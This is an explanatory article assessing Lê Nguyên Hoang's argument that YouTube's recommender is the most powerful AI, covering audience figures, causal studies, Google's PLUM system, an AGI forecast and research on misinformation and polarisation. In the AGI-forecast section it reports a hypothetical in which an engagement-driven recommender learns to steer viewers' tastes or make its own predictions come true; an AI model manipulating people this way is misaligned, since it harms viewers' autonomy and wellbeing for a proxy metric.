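# Science4All's case that YouTube's recommender is the most consequential AI

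## The channel, its author and the claim

The mathematician Lê Nguyên Hoang runs Science4All, a French-language YouTube channel about mathematics, computer science and artificial intelligence (AI). For years he has argued, on the channel and in print, that the AI systems that matter most today are those that pick the next video or post for billions of people, and that YouTube's matters more than any other.

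Hoang graduated from the École Polytechnique in France, earned his doctorate at Polytechnique Montréal and was a postdoctoral researcher at MIT. The SICT Doctoral School's speaker biography, *Lê Nguyên Hoang*, lists two jobs at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne: researching the security of AI algorithms and explaining computer science to the public. He later co-founded Tournesol, an open platform that collects people's comparisons of videos, and Calicarpa, a company that trains and advises clients on the security of machine-learning systems. The podcast directory MyPodcastData lists Science4All as having 240,000 subscribers and 19 million views. The profile of his English channel, *Science4All (english)*, showed fewer than 9,000 subscribers when the French channel had 200,000, so English readers have mostly met the argument in papers and forum posts.

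Hoang has a stake in YouTube's recommender because his own reach depends on the system he criticises, and he is also building an alternative to it, Tournesol. In an October 2019 interview with the French magazine Usbek & Rica, he called attention "le nouveau pétrole" (the new oil). He said he takes no advertising money from his channel, though a bigger audience brings contracts and makes it easier to write a book.

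### Recommenders, engagement and alignment

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user of a platform sees, based on predictions of how that user will respond. YouTube's recommender selects the videos on the home page and in the list of what to watch next. Hoang (2020), in *Science Communication Desperately Needs More Aligned Recommendation Algorithms*, also counts ordering the site's search results as one of its functions.

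Many of the predictions are based on similarities between viewers. Google's *À propos du système de recommandation de YouTube* (2021) gives the example of a viewer who likes tennis videos but has never watched a jazz video. If other people who like those tennis videos also tend to like jazz, the system may recommend jazz to that viewer. The system relies on the pattern in viewing records, so nobody at Google needs to know why tennis and jazz go together. The company adds that news can work differently.

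Engagement means the responses a platform can measure, such as clicks, likes and watch time. In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, Vendrov and Nixon observe that the most popular recommenders optimise these metrics because they are easy to measure and improve. The problem is that three hours of watch time look the same in the data whether the viewer was glad to have spent them or regretted it the next morning.

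Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what people want on reflection, rather than a measurable stand-in for it. The term comes up often on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. The forum's entry *AI alignment* refers to aligning AI with "human or moral goals", without specifying whose. Most writers there are thinking of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could do the full range of human intellectual tasks. Hoang uses "short-term alignment" for the same work on systems already in wide use.

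### How the claim developed

Hoang posts on the EA Forum as len.hoang.lnh, and in one comment he refers readers to a September 2018 paper for a longer version of his case. He writes in the comment that recommenders may be even harder to align than AGI, partly because creators respond to every change in the software with new tricks for getting promoted. He therefore wanted researchers to use recommenders for practice.

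In 2019 Hoang and El Mahdi El Mhamdi published *Le Fabuleux Chantier* ("The Fabulous Endeavor"), a book about the side effects of algorithms already in use and the risks of future ones. They had apologised for the draft's original title in its first chapter, and they dropped that title after readers on the forum objected. Hoang said in the forum discussion that the draft also had a chapter on the good that aligned AI could do, and another in which they urged Google and Facebook to organise research on AI ethics and share their own dilemmas.

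Hoang's *Short-term AI alignment as a priority cause*, which appeared on 10 February 2020, is the boldest version of the claim. He argued that algorithms already collect, store, analyse and spread information, often far better than people do, and that most good causes depend on good information. An aligned system on that scale, in his view, would help nearly all of them.

A month later, Hoang and 38 other French science YouTubers released the same video on 14 March 2020, *Coronavirus: Chaque JOUR compte* ("Each day counts"), which urged viewers to keep their distance and stay at home. It drew half a million views across at least 28 channels. Hoang estimated that it would save about ten lives over eight weeks. He assumed that half the population was already prudent, that prudence cut the number of people each patient infects from 2 to 0.8, that 80% of the viewers were already prudent, and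 that the video persuaded half of the rest. He added that ten million views might have saved hundreds of lives, and that YouTube could easily design its recommender to deliver that many views.

Hoang warned that the result was very sensitive to the assumptions. The step from ten lives to hundreds also has a weakness, since people who click on a science channel's public-health video are probably easier to persuade than people who have it recommended to them. But the example illustrates his view that good videos on vaccines or climate already exist but lack promotion. The same paper cites a 2020 Science4All video, *La bataille de l'information* ("The battle for information"), for the demand that platforms align their recommenders with good science communication.

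In the autumn of 2021 Hoang approached the subject indirectly in *Une IA a résolu la morale (ou pas)* ("An AI has solved morality (or not)"). The script is about Delphi, a program from the Allen Institute for AI that passed moral judgment on any action a user typed in. Delphi condemned killing, but it approved of almost anything once the user added "if you really want to". Hoang's explanation is that a learning algorithm becomes whatever its training data make it, and Delphi's came largely from Reddit and from paid online workers. Delphi was a toy, but Google Search, YouTube's recommender and Facebook's news feed, he continues, learn from data that are no more secure and judge billions of times a day what to show to whom.

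From there he concludes that every such algorithm is a kind of election in which disinformation campaigns get far more than one vote each. He also says in the script, without giving a source, that most Google accounts are very probably fake. His argument doesn't depend on that claim, since it requires only that someone who runs a thousand accounts has more influence than someone who runs one.

Hoang and Fourquet's *La dictature des algorithmes* ("The dictatorship of algorithms") appeared on 21 March 2024. The publisher's blurb has the harshest wording of all, describing the "unique objectif" ("sole aim") of recommenders as capturing as much attention as possible for profit. Hoang's 2020 paper was more careful, crediting YouTube with consulting the World Health Organization on medical misinformation and Facebook with showing people less material that nearly breaks its rules.

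By then chatbots had drawn most of the public's attention to a different kind of AI, and Hoang had to defend his choice of subject. A long interview with him for the podcast *Le Futurologue* covers OpenAI and the idea of pausing AI. Its chapter list in MyPodcastData includes "Super IA vs IA de recommandation" and a question about why anyone should focus on recommenders.

### Four meanings of "most powerful"

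When Hoang ranks recommenders above other AI, he may be making a claim about influence, capability, harm or urgency, and each claim needs different evidence.

The 2020 paper describes YouTube's recommender as "overwhelmingly more influential than anyone else". This claim is about influence on YouTube, and it is hard to dispute because most views there start from a recommendation. A few lines later, Hoang makes a much larger claim, hedged with "arguably", that the recommender is "the entity that controls the flow of information in the world the most". That would put it ahead of governments, broadcasters and every other algorithm.

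A feed that listed posts from newest to oldest would have enormous influence if two billion people used it, but almost no intelligence, so influence does not establish capability. Hoang claims both for recommenders. Writing as len.hoang.lnh some time after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020, he called them "today's most sophisticated maximization algorithms", arguing that companies had spent far more money and computing power on them than on GPT-3. He also appealed to the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a system's capability and its goal can vary independently. If that is right, the modest task of picking videos does not show how sophisticated the software is, and spending is only a rough guide to what a system can do.

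Hoang calls recommenders "major risk factors", a term he takes from the philosopher Toby Ord. He argues that they turn attention away from the most pressing problems and so make disasters harder to prevent. His example is a public so absorbed in political scandals that it neglects a pandemic much worse than COVID-19. He does not rank recommenders above every other risk factor.

The claim about urgency ranks short-term alignment above other causes. In the February 2020 post, Hoang called it "today's greatest priority cause" and meant this to hold even for readers who don't worry about AGI. This claim needs the most evidence, because a huge problem can still be a poor use of effort if many people already work on it or if nobody can make progress. Hoang admitted in the discussion that the chance of progress was the hardest part to estimate.

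### The February 2021 video

One video shows how easy it is to confuse these claims. On 19 February 2021 Margaret Mitchell, who led a team of AI ethics researchers at Google, announced on Twitter that the company had fired her (Fortune, 2021). Her former co-lead, Timnit Gebru, had already left after a dispute over a research paper about language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text. According to Fast Company's *Timnit Gebru's ouster shows how Big Tech dominates AI ethics*, the paper criticised these models' biases and the carbon emissions from the computing they require. Google wanted the authors to retract it or remove the names of Google employees. Gebru refused, and the company abruptly announced her departure.

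Hoang published a video within four days. On 23 February, the LinuxFr user Space_e_man (2021) reposted it with Hoang's French summary in *Google démantèle son éthique (et tout le monde s'en fout...)*, roughly "Google is dismantling its ethics (and nobody gives a damn)". The summary begins with the two dismissals. Hoang then writes that Google had meanwhile developed algorithms in a very opaque way and trained them on immense quantities of unsecured data, practices the two women had criticised. He adds that the company would probably soon put these algorithms on billions of people's phones, without an internal or external audit. He found this "absolument terrifiant", and was even more frightened that the public, the press, the industry and the universities were all ignoring the story.

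He presented the video to English readers in an EA Forum post, *Google's ethics is alarming*. There he called the situation a "worst-case scenario in terms of AI Safety governance", because competition was leading companies to put performance ahead of safety and they faced no legal or public pressure to do otherwise.

Much of this concerns language models and not recommenders. The post describes Google's new systems as "the most sophisticated AIs ever built", at least six times bigger than OpenAI's, the biggest of which was GPT-3. Days earlier, on 18 February, Hoang had given a talk at the Conférences de Montréal en éthique de l'intelligence artificielle, and the abstract of *Recommendation Algorithms as a Fantastic Opportunity for Good* (2021) uses nearly the same phrase, "today's most sophisticated AI systems", for the software that runs social media feeds. The two kinds of system overlap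 a little. Fast Company reported that language models played a part in almost every English query on Google, although that concerns search and not the YouTube home page. The dismissals are only indirect evidence about YouTube's recommender. If a company pushes out the people who criticise one of its products, outsiders have less reason to trust its checks on the others. That argument is about supervision and doesn't establish which of Google's systems is the most capable or the most influential.

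The video also compared Google with Boeing. One forum reader summarized the point as Google bearing responsibility for searches that lead to bad medical advice, much as Boeing does for plane crashes. The script on Delphi later that year gives an example in which Google had advised people to hold down someone having an epileptic seizure and give them food. The comparison works best for testing, because an airliner needs a certificate from an outside authority before it carries passengers, while a search engine reaches far more people without one. It works less well for blame, because passengers can do nothing about a faulty aircraft, while bad advice on the web usually has an author other than Google and a reader who may or may not follow it. Hoang's answer in the Delphi script is that many people do what Google tells them.

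The readers who replied to *Google's ethics is alarming* objected mainly to how he told the story. One called the video "quite sensationalist" and complained that it stated as fact that Google had fired Gebru. By Google's account, she had set conditions for staying and the company had accepted her resignation. Another reader said a fair version would have mentioned that Google wanted the paper to include recent research on reducing bias in language models, that Gebru had written to colleagues telling them to stop work on diversity documents because it made no difference, and that the company accused Mitchell of sharing internal correspondence with outsiders. This reader took no side on whether any of it justified the dismissals.

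The complaint about omissions is fair, since viewers cannot weigh a dispute after hearing only one side. But Hoang's position on whether Gebru resigned has more support than the first critic allowed. Simonite (2021) concluded in the Wired feature *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that Google "forced her out". None of the critics addressed the charge that the models would reach billions of people without an outside audit.

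The reader who disliked the Boeing comparison also complained that video is hard to search, quote or answer, and asked Hoang to post text in future. Someone replied that the post linked to the script, though perhaps it had not done so at first. A third reader wanted Google's researchers to feel free to speak up but doubted that the founders of the ethics team had been the right people for the job. As an example, the reader said that one of them had answered a question about political violence with an obscenity. A reply included the question, which asked whether she favoured mob violence "as long as it comes from the left".

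## Whether YouTube's recommender is the most powerful AI

Hoang's argument from influence has two premises: information shapes what people believe and do, and YouTube's algorithm directs more of it than any other person, institution or program. If both hold, the algorithm is the most powerful AI in the world, even if its code is fairly simple. The first premise depends on experiments about how exposure changes beliefs, and the second on how many people watch YouTube and how much of their viewing the algorithm decides.

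### The size of the audience

In 2020 Hoang said YouTube had 2 billion users who watched for an average of 30 minutes a day, or 1 billion hours in total. He also cited an estimate of 6.8 billion views a day on YouTube, compared with 5.9 billion searches on Google. Quartz had already reported the billion-hour figure in January 2018. In the talk *Teaching Gemini to Speak YouTube*, YouTube's Devansh Tandon (2025) put the audience at more than 2 billion people a day. In May 2025 YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, told a conference that people watch over a billion hours on televisions, according to a transcript from Alphabet (2025), Google's parent company. If he meant per day, television alone now accounts for as much viewing as the whole site did in 2018.

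Even an audience of this size doesn't show that YouTube's algorithm directs more information than anything else. *Recommendation Algorithms, a Neglected Opportunity for Public Health* (Hoang, Faucon and El-Mhamdi, 2020) quotes an estimate that internet users spent 144 minutes a day on social media in 2019. Half an hour on YouTube is about a fifth of that. This may well be the biggest single share, but it leaves most of the time to other companies' algorithms, and the estimate doesn't include broadcasters, schools or conversation. Views also measure influence poorly. YouTube says most people come for music and entertainment, and one search about a lump or a mortgage can matter more than an evening of songs.

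### The 70% figure

Hoang often repeats that 70% of YouTube views result from recommendations. The number comes from Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, who gave it at the CES technology fair in January 2018. According to Tubefilter's *YouTube Says 70% Of All Watch Time Is Driven By Its Own Recommendations* (2018), he attributed 70% of watch time, not views, to recommendations as opposed to search. CBS News' *CES* (2018) has "more than 75 percent" from the same panel. Either way, the figure is an executive's statement about his own product and is almost nine years old.

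The company has been vaguer since. The French version of Google's 2021 post attributes more than half of viewing to recommendations, ahead of subscriptions and search. The English version on YouTube's blog uses the phrase "a significant amount" instead. In 2025 Tandon spoke of "a large majority" of watch time. Most viewing seems to start from a recommendation, but the 70% figure is not a current measurement.

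Hoang's texts are also inconsistent about what the figure covers. In his article with Faucon and El-Mhamdi, the 70% excludes search, subscription feeds and links from other sites, but the paper he wrote alone that year includes answering searches among the recommendation algorithm's jobs. On that wider definition, the algorithm's share should be above 70%, because it also orders search results. But someone who types "how to fix a bicycle chain" has already decided most of what they will watch, so it would be odd to give the algorithm full credit for the view.

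The share of views that come from recommendations doesn't measure how much the recommender changes what people watch. Suppose a fan of a mathematics channel opens YouTube, sees the channel's new video on the home page and clicks. The view counts as recommended, but the fan would probably have searched for the channel without the recommendation. To find out what the recommender changed, researchers have to compare what people watched with what they would have watched under some other system.

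*Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) used sudden surges in traffic to particular Amazon products to separate clicks caused by the recommender from "convenience clicks" by people who would have reached the product anyway. It concluded that the recommender caused only about a quarter of the traffic that came through it.

Netflix offers a closer comparison. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, modelled the choices of two million American users among about 7,000 titles. In their simulations, engagement fell by 12% when a list of popular titles replaced the personalised system, and by 16% when the recommendations were random. (Netflix employed or paid all of the researchers, though they also checked the model against a randomised experiment.)

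These results weaken Hoang's case less than they seem to, because he cares more about which videos people watch than about how many. In the same model, recommending a title to an average user tripled the chance that they would watch it. A catalogue of 7,000 titles is also tiny compared with YouTube's 20 billion videos, most of which nobody would find by browsing.

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) describes a more direct test, on YouTube itself, for political videos. Automated accounts, or bots, all began by watching the same sequence of videos so that YouTube's software would treat them as the same person. Some then kept imitating a real user's choices, while others picked from the recommendations by fixed rules. The gap between the two groups measures the user's own preferences. In a report from the University of Pennsylvania,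 where the researchers work, Reissman and Gardiner (2024) said these preferences played the primary role in what people watched.

There is also evidence that small changes to a feed can have large effects. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment on a platform that serves its average user about 400 videos a day. A campaign altered at most one recommendation in 400, yet total use rose by about 2% during the campaign week and night-time use by nearly 15%. Some of the effect lasted for several weeks. So a recommender can have a strong causal effect even though most views of the videos it recommends would have happened anyway.

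### Two worked examples

Hoang asked what would happen if YouTube recommended good science videos twice as often. If 70% of their reach now comes from recommendations, doubling that part would bring the total to 0.3 + 2 × 0.7 = 1.7 times its present level, a rise of 70%. He called this a first-order approximation and said it was unclear whether further effects would raise or lower the figure.

This calculation counts every added recommendation as an added view. If only a quarter of them added a view, as on Amazon, the rise would be 0.7 × 0.25, or about 18%. That is probably too low for YouTube, since people can't search for a video they have never heard of. The 0.7 is a site-wide average, and science channels with loyal subscribers may depend less on recommendations.

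His other example is the French COVID-19 video, which saved an estimated ten lives. He assumes that 100,000 of its half a million viewers were not yet prudent and that the video persuaded half of them. Those 50,000 people are less than 0.1% of the French population, but they matter in the model because each infection they avoided would have led to others for eight weeks.

Exponential growth also makes the estimate sensitive to small changes in its inputs. If half the population is prudent, Hoang's figures of 0.8 and 2 infections per patient average 1.4. If a new round of infections starts every five days, there are about eleven rounds in eight weeks, and one case leads to about 40 in the last round. With an average of 1.5, it leads to about 86. A difference far too small for anyone to have measured in March 2020 would therefore more than double the result, which supports his own warning.

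Ten million views would be twenty times as many, so the estimate would rise by simple proportion to 200 lives, in line with his "hundreds". A wider audience would also include a larger share of imprudent people than the video's actual viewers (up to half instead of a fifth, on his assumptions), so there would be more people to persuade, though they might be harder to convince.

In both examples, someone at YouTube decides to change the algorithm. The company made such a change in 2012, when it added watch time to the recommender's signals. YouTube says total views immediately dropped by 20%, but it kept the change because it thought viewers would get more value. The people who choose what the software is trained to do hold this real power over what people watch. Hoang blurs the difference between Google's power and the software's by calling the algorithm the most powerful "entity" in the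 flow of information.

### The argument from capability

Hoang's claim that recommenders are also the most sophisticated AI needs separate support. He supports it partly with the orthogonality thesis, the idea that an AI's capability and goals are independent. The usual example is an imaginary superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. Writing as len.hoang.lnh, he concluded there is no reason to think a recommender could never become an AGI.

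The thesis rebuts the objection that software with a task as trivial as picking cat videos must be unintelligent. But it shows only that such software could be intelligent. A superintelligent thermostat is also possible, and that is no evidence that existing thermostats are intelligent. To show that recommenders are very capable, Hoang needs evidence about the systems that companies have built.

As evidence, he said that companies had invested more in recommenders than in GPT-3, and he thought the profits at stake might keep recommenders ahead. Vendrov and Nixon likewise wrote that recommenders use "a significant fraction of global computing power". Neither text breaks the total down, and he compared many companies' spending over many years with spending on a single model.

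len.hoang.lnh also warned against dismissing recommenders too soon. YouTube receives 500 hours of new video a minute and processes it for copyright, hate speech and captions, so no human can see more than a sliver of what its algorithms learn from. That is a good reason for outsiders to be humble about what these systems can do, but ignorance doesn't favour a high estimate over a low one.

### The AGI forecast

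In *Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk* (2021), Adam Shimi reported that Hoang saw a high probability of YouTube's algorithm reaching AGI level within about ten years, so by about 2031. Shimi thought it less likely but had become less dismissive of the idea, because better recommendations make YouTube more money, the site holds a vast record of human behaviour to learn from, and Google can afford to train enormous models.

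Shimi also worried that a recommender that gains from longer viewing could learn to push people towards tastes that keep them watching, or to make its own predictions come true. If it showed enough people a video predicting that a stock would crash, they might sell and cause the crash. One commenter doubted that a model trained on past data would learn this, because its actions can't change data that already exist. Someone replied that the problem applied more to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions.

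The main objection to the forecast was cost. GPT-3 then cost about 6 cents per 1,000 tokens (the pieces of words that language models read and write). A commenter expected powerful AI to need models several orders of magnitude larger, which might cost 6 cents per token, while creators earned only 1 to 3 cents per ad view. Recommendations at that price would lose money. Someone replied that the relevant income was YouTube's, not the creators', so the commenter redid the estimate for a model 100 times bigger than GPT-3. Revenue would have to rise about thirtyfold to pay for it, and the commenter found it hard to imagine better recommendations making viewers spend that much more. The commenter then became less sure, because GPT-3 was itself about 100 times bigger than its predecessor and was much better.

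The same commenter thought it was about as important that YouTube was not trying to build an AGI, and said that another company with as much money and that explicit aim would build one first. Someone accepted this point in a reply.

Another reader asked whether it mattered that the algorithm could only recommend existing videos. Hoang's answer, passed on in the discussion, was that YouTube has so many videos that one usually comes close to meeting a broad request. This works for a request like "someone arguing against Thomas Kuhn", but not for anything nobody has filmed yet, which includes most of the new research that people hope for, or fear, from an AGI.

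### How YouTube builds its recommender

Google has since published enough about the system to check parts of this debate. The recommender is a chain of models. The first stage retrieves candidates from billions of videos, and later stages rank them. For years the main retrieval model relied on a huge table, learned from who had watched what, that stored a list of numbers for each of roughly ten million videos. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) reports that the neural network that combined this information made up only 0.4% of the model's parameters, so the model consisted mostly of the table.

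PLUM is the newer method, already in use on YouTube by October 2025, and it starts from a small language model in Google's Gemini family. Engineers first give each video a short code based on its text, images and sound. Tandon compares these codes to the words of a new language, in which the first part might stand for sports and a later part for volleyball. Similar videos share the beginning of their codes. The model then trains on viewing histories and video descriptions until it can connect the codes with ordinary language. Finally, it learns to predict the code of the next video a person will click on from roughly their last 100 videos. Engineers weight the training towards clicks that score well on a measure of user experience.

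He and colleagues added PLUM's suggestions for some users and gave others the same number of extra suggestions from the best older model. PLUM increased views modestly, by 0.8% for long videos and 0.39% for YouTube's short ones. They also tested how much the language model's general knowledge helped. After training on YouTube's data, a model that started from Gemini included the right video in its top ten predictions 28% of the time, compared with 27% for one that started from scratch. This suggests that picking videos well takes a lot of data about viewers but little knowledge of the world.

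Hoang's claim about computing power is better supported. The PLUM model trains on about 250 million examples a day. Assuming about 1,500 tokens per example, as in the team's experiments, and the usual six operations per token for each of the 900 million parameters in use, that takes about 2 × 10²¹ operations a day. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³, so this one part of YouTube's recommender would pass GPT-3's total in about five months, and YouTube's older model needed nearly twice as much computing as PLUM. But most of that computing is used to keep the model up to date. YouTube gains millions of videos a day and has to recommend a new Taylor Swift video within minutes or hours, as Tandon explained, so the model trains continuously.

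The commenter who worried about cost in 2021 was largely right. Tandon said there was "no way" to serve Gemini Pro, one of Google's larger models, to billions of people a day. His team had to use much smaller models and cut the cost of running them by more than 95% before launching. He also said that a model trained too heavily on video codes lost its ability to produce English. Optimising for recommendations had made that model less general, the opposite of the path to AGI that Hoang had in mind.

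### Recommenders and chatbots in 2026

GPT-3 is no longer a useful comparison. The best language models of late 2026 write and test software, prove new mathematical theorems and work as agents that carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. YouTube's recommender does none of this, and its newest parts are small models derived from a general model that Google built for other purposes. Ranking the recommender first by capability is therefore wrong today. Recommenders keep an advantage only at recommendation, where He and colleagues note that unmodified language models still perform worse than specialised systems.

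Chatbots and YouTube's recommender are closer in influence. Chatbots now have an audience of the same order of magnitude as YouTube's, and they write answers themselves, while YouTube can only recommend existing videos. But chatbots mostly respond to questions, whereas a recommender can show millions of people a subject they would never have asked about, including news about chatbots. This is probably the best reason for Hoang to have kept focusing on recommenders after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, as he did in his 2024 book with Fourquet and in the *Futurologue* interview.

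The two kinds of system are also merging. Snapchat already uses a language model to retrieve short videos, according to *LLM-Based Generative Retrieval for Snapchat Content Recommendation* (2026). In *GenRec*, Li, Houthooft and Medapati (2026) found that a ranker built on Netflix's own language model beat the company's existing ranker in a large test. Tubefilter's *More AI* reports that YouTube has tried out a feed that viewers steer with written requests. Semafor's *How YouTube is navigating an AI tightrope* describes a feature called Ask YouTube, which answers questions with existing clips connected by AI-written text. Tandon expects recommenders eventually to make videos for a single viewer. That would remove the limit that Shimi's reader pointed out in 2021, though the ability would come from generative models rather than from years of training to pick what to show next.

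## Misinformation, neglected news and the capture of attention

Hoang blames recommenders for promoting false or misleading videos, burying important ones, and keeping people watching longer than they would choose on reflection. Each of these harms can happen without the others. A feed of football highlights misleads nobody but leaves no room for news of an epidemic, and a viewer may be content with a feed full of conspiracy theories.

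Misinformation, neglected news and the capture of attention are all possible because engagement doesn't measure whether a video is true or important, or whether the viewer was glad to have seen it. YouTube's engineers also train the recommender on a measure of user experience, so the mechanisms described below are tendencies and not a full account of the system.

### How each harm is supposed to happen

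Checking facts, reading the literature and consulting experts all cost money, while some people have political or financial motives to promote claims whether or not they are true. Hoang and colleagues therefore expect low-quality information to dominate wherever human and automated moderation are both poor. A startling claim about a vaccine is cheap to film and attracts clicks. The recommender learns from those clicks and offers the video to similar viewers. After repeated exposure, some of them come to believe the claim, and a few decide not to vaccinate their children. A true story about a child who died some months after a vaccination can mislead viewers just as well as a false claim.

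Hoang gives the example of measles, which killed 140,000 people in 2018 according to the World Health Organization. He supposed that better information could have prevented 10% of those deaths, which would be 14,000, though he wrote "tens of thousands". The 10% is an illustration and doesn't come from data. Most measles deaths happen in poor countries with weak health services, where many parents cannot easily get the vaccine, so the share that better videos could prevent may be much lower.

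The second harm is what Hoang calls mute news, important information that few people see because less important material crowds it out. A home page has limited room, so if the recommender ranks videos by predicted response, a report on a distant epidemic loses its place to one on a celebrity quarrel, even when both are accurate. The report's maker then has a reason to choose another subject next time. Hoang pointed to a video about effective health charities on the channel Looking Glass Universe, which had only a fraction of the views of the channel's other videos. But low views alone can't show whether the recommender rarely recommended a video or viewers weren't interested.

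Hoang suggested that mute news may be a greater concern than fake news, and that the main misinformation today may be "the prevalence of unimportant information". He borrowed part of the argument from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who wrote that censorship now works by flooding people with irrelevant material until they don't know what to pay attention to. The French COVID-19 video fits this description, since about 99% of the population never saw it.

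Deleting videos does little about this problem. YouTube said in 2020 that it had removed 200,000 videos as part of its work against medical misinformation. When YouTube removes a false video, the recommender shows whatever it ranks next, probably another entertaining video rather than the neglected report. Hoang also feared that removals would look like censorship and strengthen the conspiracy theories they were meant to stop. He preferred that YouTube promote good videos, but someone would then have to decide which subjects are important, and he thought full agreement on that was "likely hopeless".

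The third harm arises because people click on some videos by choice and on others on impulse, when a title or a face catches their eye. The recommender learns what triggers the impulse and supplies more of it, so viewers stay longer and produce more data of the same kind. Hoang is concerned about clickbait and divisive videos, but also about health, because an evening of binge-watching leaves no time for exercise and videos can encourage people to eat fast food. Hoang and colleagues add that Instagram posts with suicide hashtags draw more engagement than others, so the platform's algorithm might favour them, even though stories about suicide seem to increase the risk of suicide. They also say that social media use seems to benefit mental health overall, but they link excessive scrolling to depression.

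Misinformation can also spread without recommenders. Hoang and colleagues mention *Hold Up*, a French documentary full of COVID-19 conspiracy theories, which spread through Vimeo and shared extracts and raised more than €330,000 on two crowdfunding sites. People also forward junk news in WhatsApp groups. So when a falsehood does well on YouTube, the recommender isn't necessarily the cause.

### The Facebook experiment

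When a reader of Hoang's February 2020 forum post asked for numbers, Hoang replied that the impact of recommenders was very hard to quantify and offered one experiment as evidence. He wrote that Facebook had removed 10% of the negative posts from some people's news feeds and 10% of the positive posts from others'. Within a week, he said, the first group was posting more positive material and the second more negative, though he didn't say how big the effect was. He called the change to the feed minimal and said that an aligned recommender could alter the whole feed for much longer.

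*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported a tiny effect among 689,003 people who used Facebook in English during one week of January 2012. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word from a list. Each time a person loaded the feed, the software left out each post of one kind with a fixed probability, between 10% and 90% depending on the person. Many users therefore lost far more than the 10% that Hoang mentioned, although they could still find the missing posts on their friends' own pages. Control groups lost a similar share of posts at random.

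People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and those who saw fewer negative posts used about 0.7 fewer negative words per thousand. Both differences equal roughly 0.02 standard deviations, the usual measure of how much people vary. The effects on the opposite emotion were smaller, some as small as 0.001 standard deviations. People also wrote less when they saw fewer emotional posts, with a 3.3% drop when the missing posts were positive.

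Kramer and his co-authors argued that small effects matter on a site of Facebook's size, where even an effect of 0.001 standard deviations would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. The arithmetic is fair, but it counts words, and a person can pick up a cheerful tone from friends without feeling any happier. The result also doesn't show what Hoang's comment implies, that a larger change to the feed would have had a much larger effect. In their article, Hoang, Faucon and El-Mhamdi more accurately wrote that the experiment "slightly" changed behaviour.

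The experiment is also famous for the ethical concerns it raised. Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, worried in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook might not have obtained informed consent or let people opt out, but he did not dispute the findings.

### Misinformation and rabbit holes on YouTube

The closest test did not support Hoang's vaccine example. In a University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign study, researchers asked paid online workers and participants trained by the World Health Organization to look for anti-vaccine videos. They found no strong evidence that YouTube had promoted anti-vaccine sentiment during the COVID-19 pandemic.

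Other audits are less reassuring. *Auditing YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm for Misinformation Filter Bubbles* (Srba, Moro and colleagues, 2023) found no significant improvement since a similar earlier study in how much misinformation YouTube recommended. But the bubble was easy to escape, because recommendations improved suddenly when videos debunking a false claim were watched after videos promoting it. Science Feedback's *An unfair algorithmic advantage* compared accounts before the 2024 European Parliament elections and found that, on EU and election subjects, low-credibility accounts got 2.4 times as many YouTube views per 1,000 followers as high-credibility ones. Science Feedback suspects that recommenders trained on engagement are responsible, but view counts can't confirm this, because links from other sites or a keener audience could produce the same gap.

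Researchers have studied political extremism on YouTube far more than vaccine videos. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the New York Times that YouTube might be among the century's most powerful radicalising instruments, because it seemed to recommend ever more extreme versions of whatever a person watched. This idea is called the "rabbit hole" theory. A "filter bubble" is milder, since the recommender keeps showing one side's views but they needn't become more extreme.

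*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reviews the research that followed. Ribeiro's team examined more than 330,000 videos and found that people who commented on milder fringe channels often went on to comment on far-right ones. Comments can't show whether the recommender led these people there or they were already heading that way. In 2021, Hosseinmardi's team used browsing records to show that people often arrived at political videos through links on other websites. Chen's team combined a national survey with browser records and found that few people watched extremist channels. Those who did tended to subscribe to them already and to score high on hostile sexism.

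In 2024, Hosseinmardi's team tested YouTube's recommender with bots and found that viewers' own preferences mattered most. Brown's *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (2024) quotes a co-author, Ribeiro, as concluding that people who followed the algorithm at random would probably consume less radical content than they do now. The bots also showed that a history of extremist viewing quickly stops affecting recommendations once an account switches to moderate videos. Haroon's team, using 100,000 bots, concluded that YouTube did direct right-wing accounts to extreme material, though the videos became only slightly more extreme along the way. Both findings can be true, because the recommender may offer a right-wing viewer something more extreme than the last video but less extreme than what a committed viewer finds unaided.

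Most of these data come from after 2019, when YouTube changed its recommender to reduce such material. Chen's team thought the change might explain why they found so few rabbit holes, according to Popular Science's *YouTube’s extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow*. Tufekci may therefore have been right at the time she wrote. Hoang and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that platforms had made measurable progress on conspiracy theories.

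### Slanted recommendations and opinions

Audits show what YouTube recommends. To find out whether those recommendations change people's minds, Liu and colleagues built a copy of the site and ran four experiments with 8,883 Americans. In the first three, each person watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose the next from four real YouTube recommendations, for up to five videos. For some people, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, and for the others, two did. Sessions averaged about 23 minutes.

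The slanted version raised the share of liberal videos in liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered it in conservatives' choices by 12, but their opinions barely moved. The two exceptions were in the third experiment, where conservatives became 0.03 points more conservative on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05 points the same way. In the fourth experiment, people watched a fixed sequence of videos, and whether the sequence grew more extreme made no difference to their opinions.

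Twenty-three minutes is short next to years of YouTube, but it is long for this kind of research. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which videos lasting less than a minute on average changed people's views on immigration and welfare. The starting video also affected moderates in their own experiments, so they could detect persuasion when it happened. Their comparison was mild, however, since it was between three like-minded recommendations out of four and two out of four. (An earlier version, Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, lists an unrestricted grant from Meta, Facebook's owner, among its funding.)

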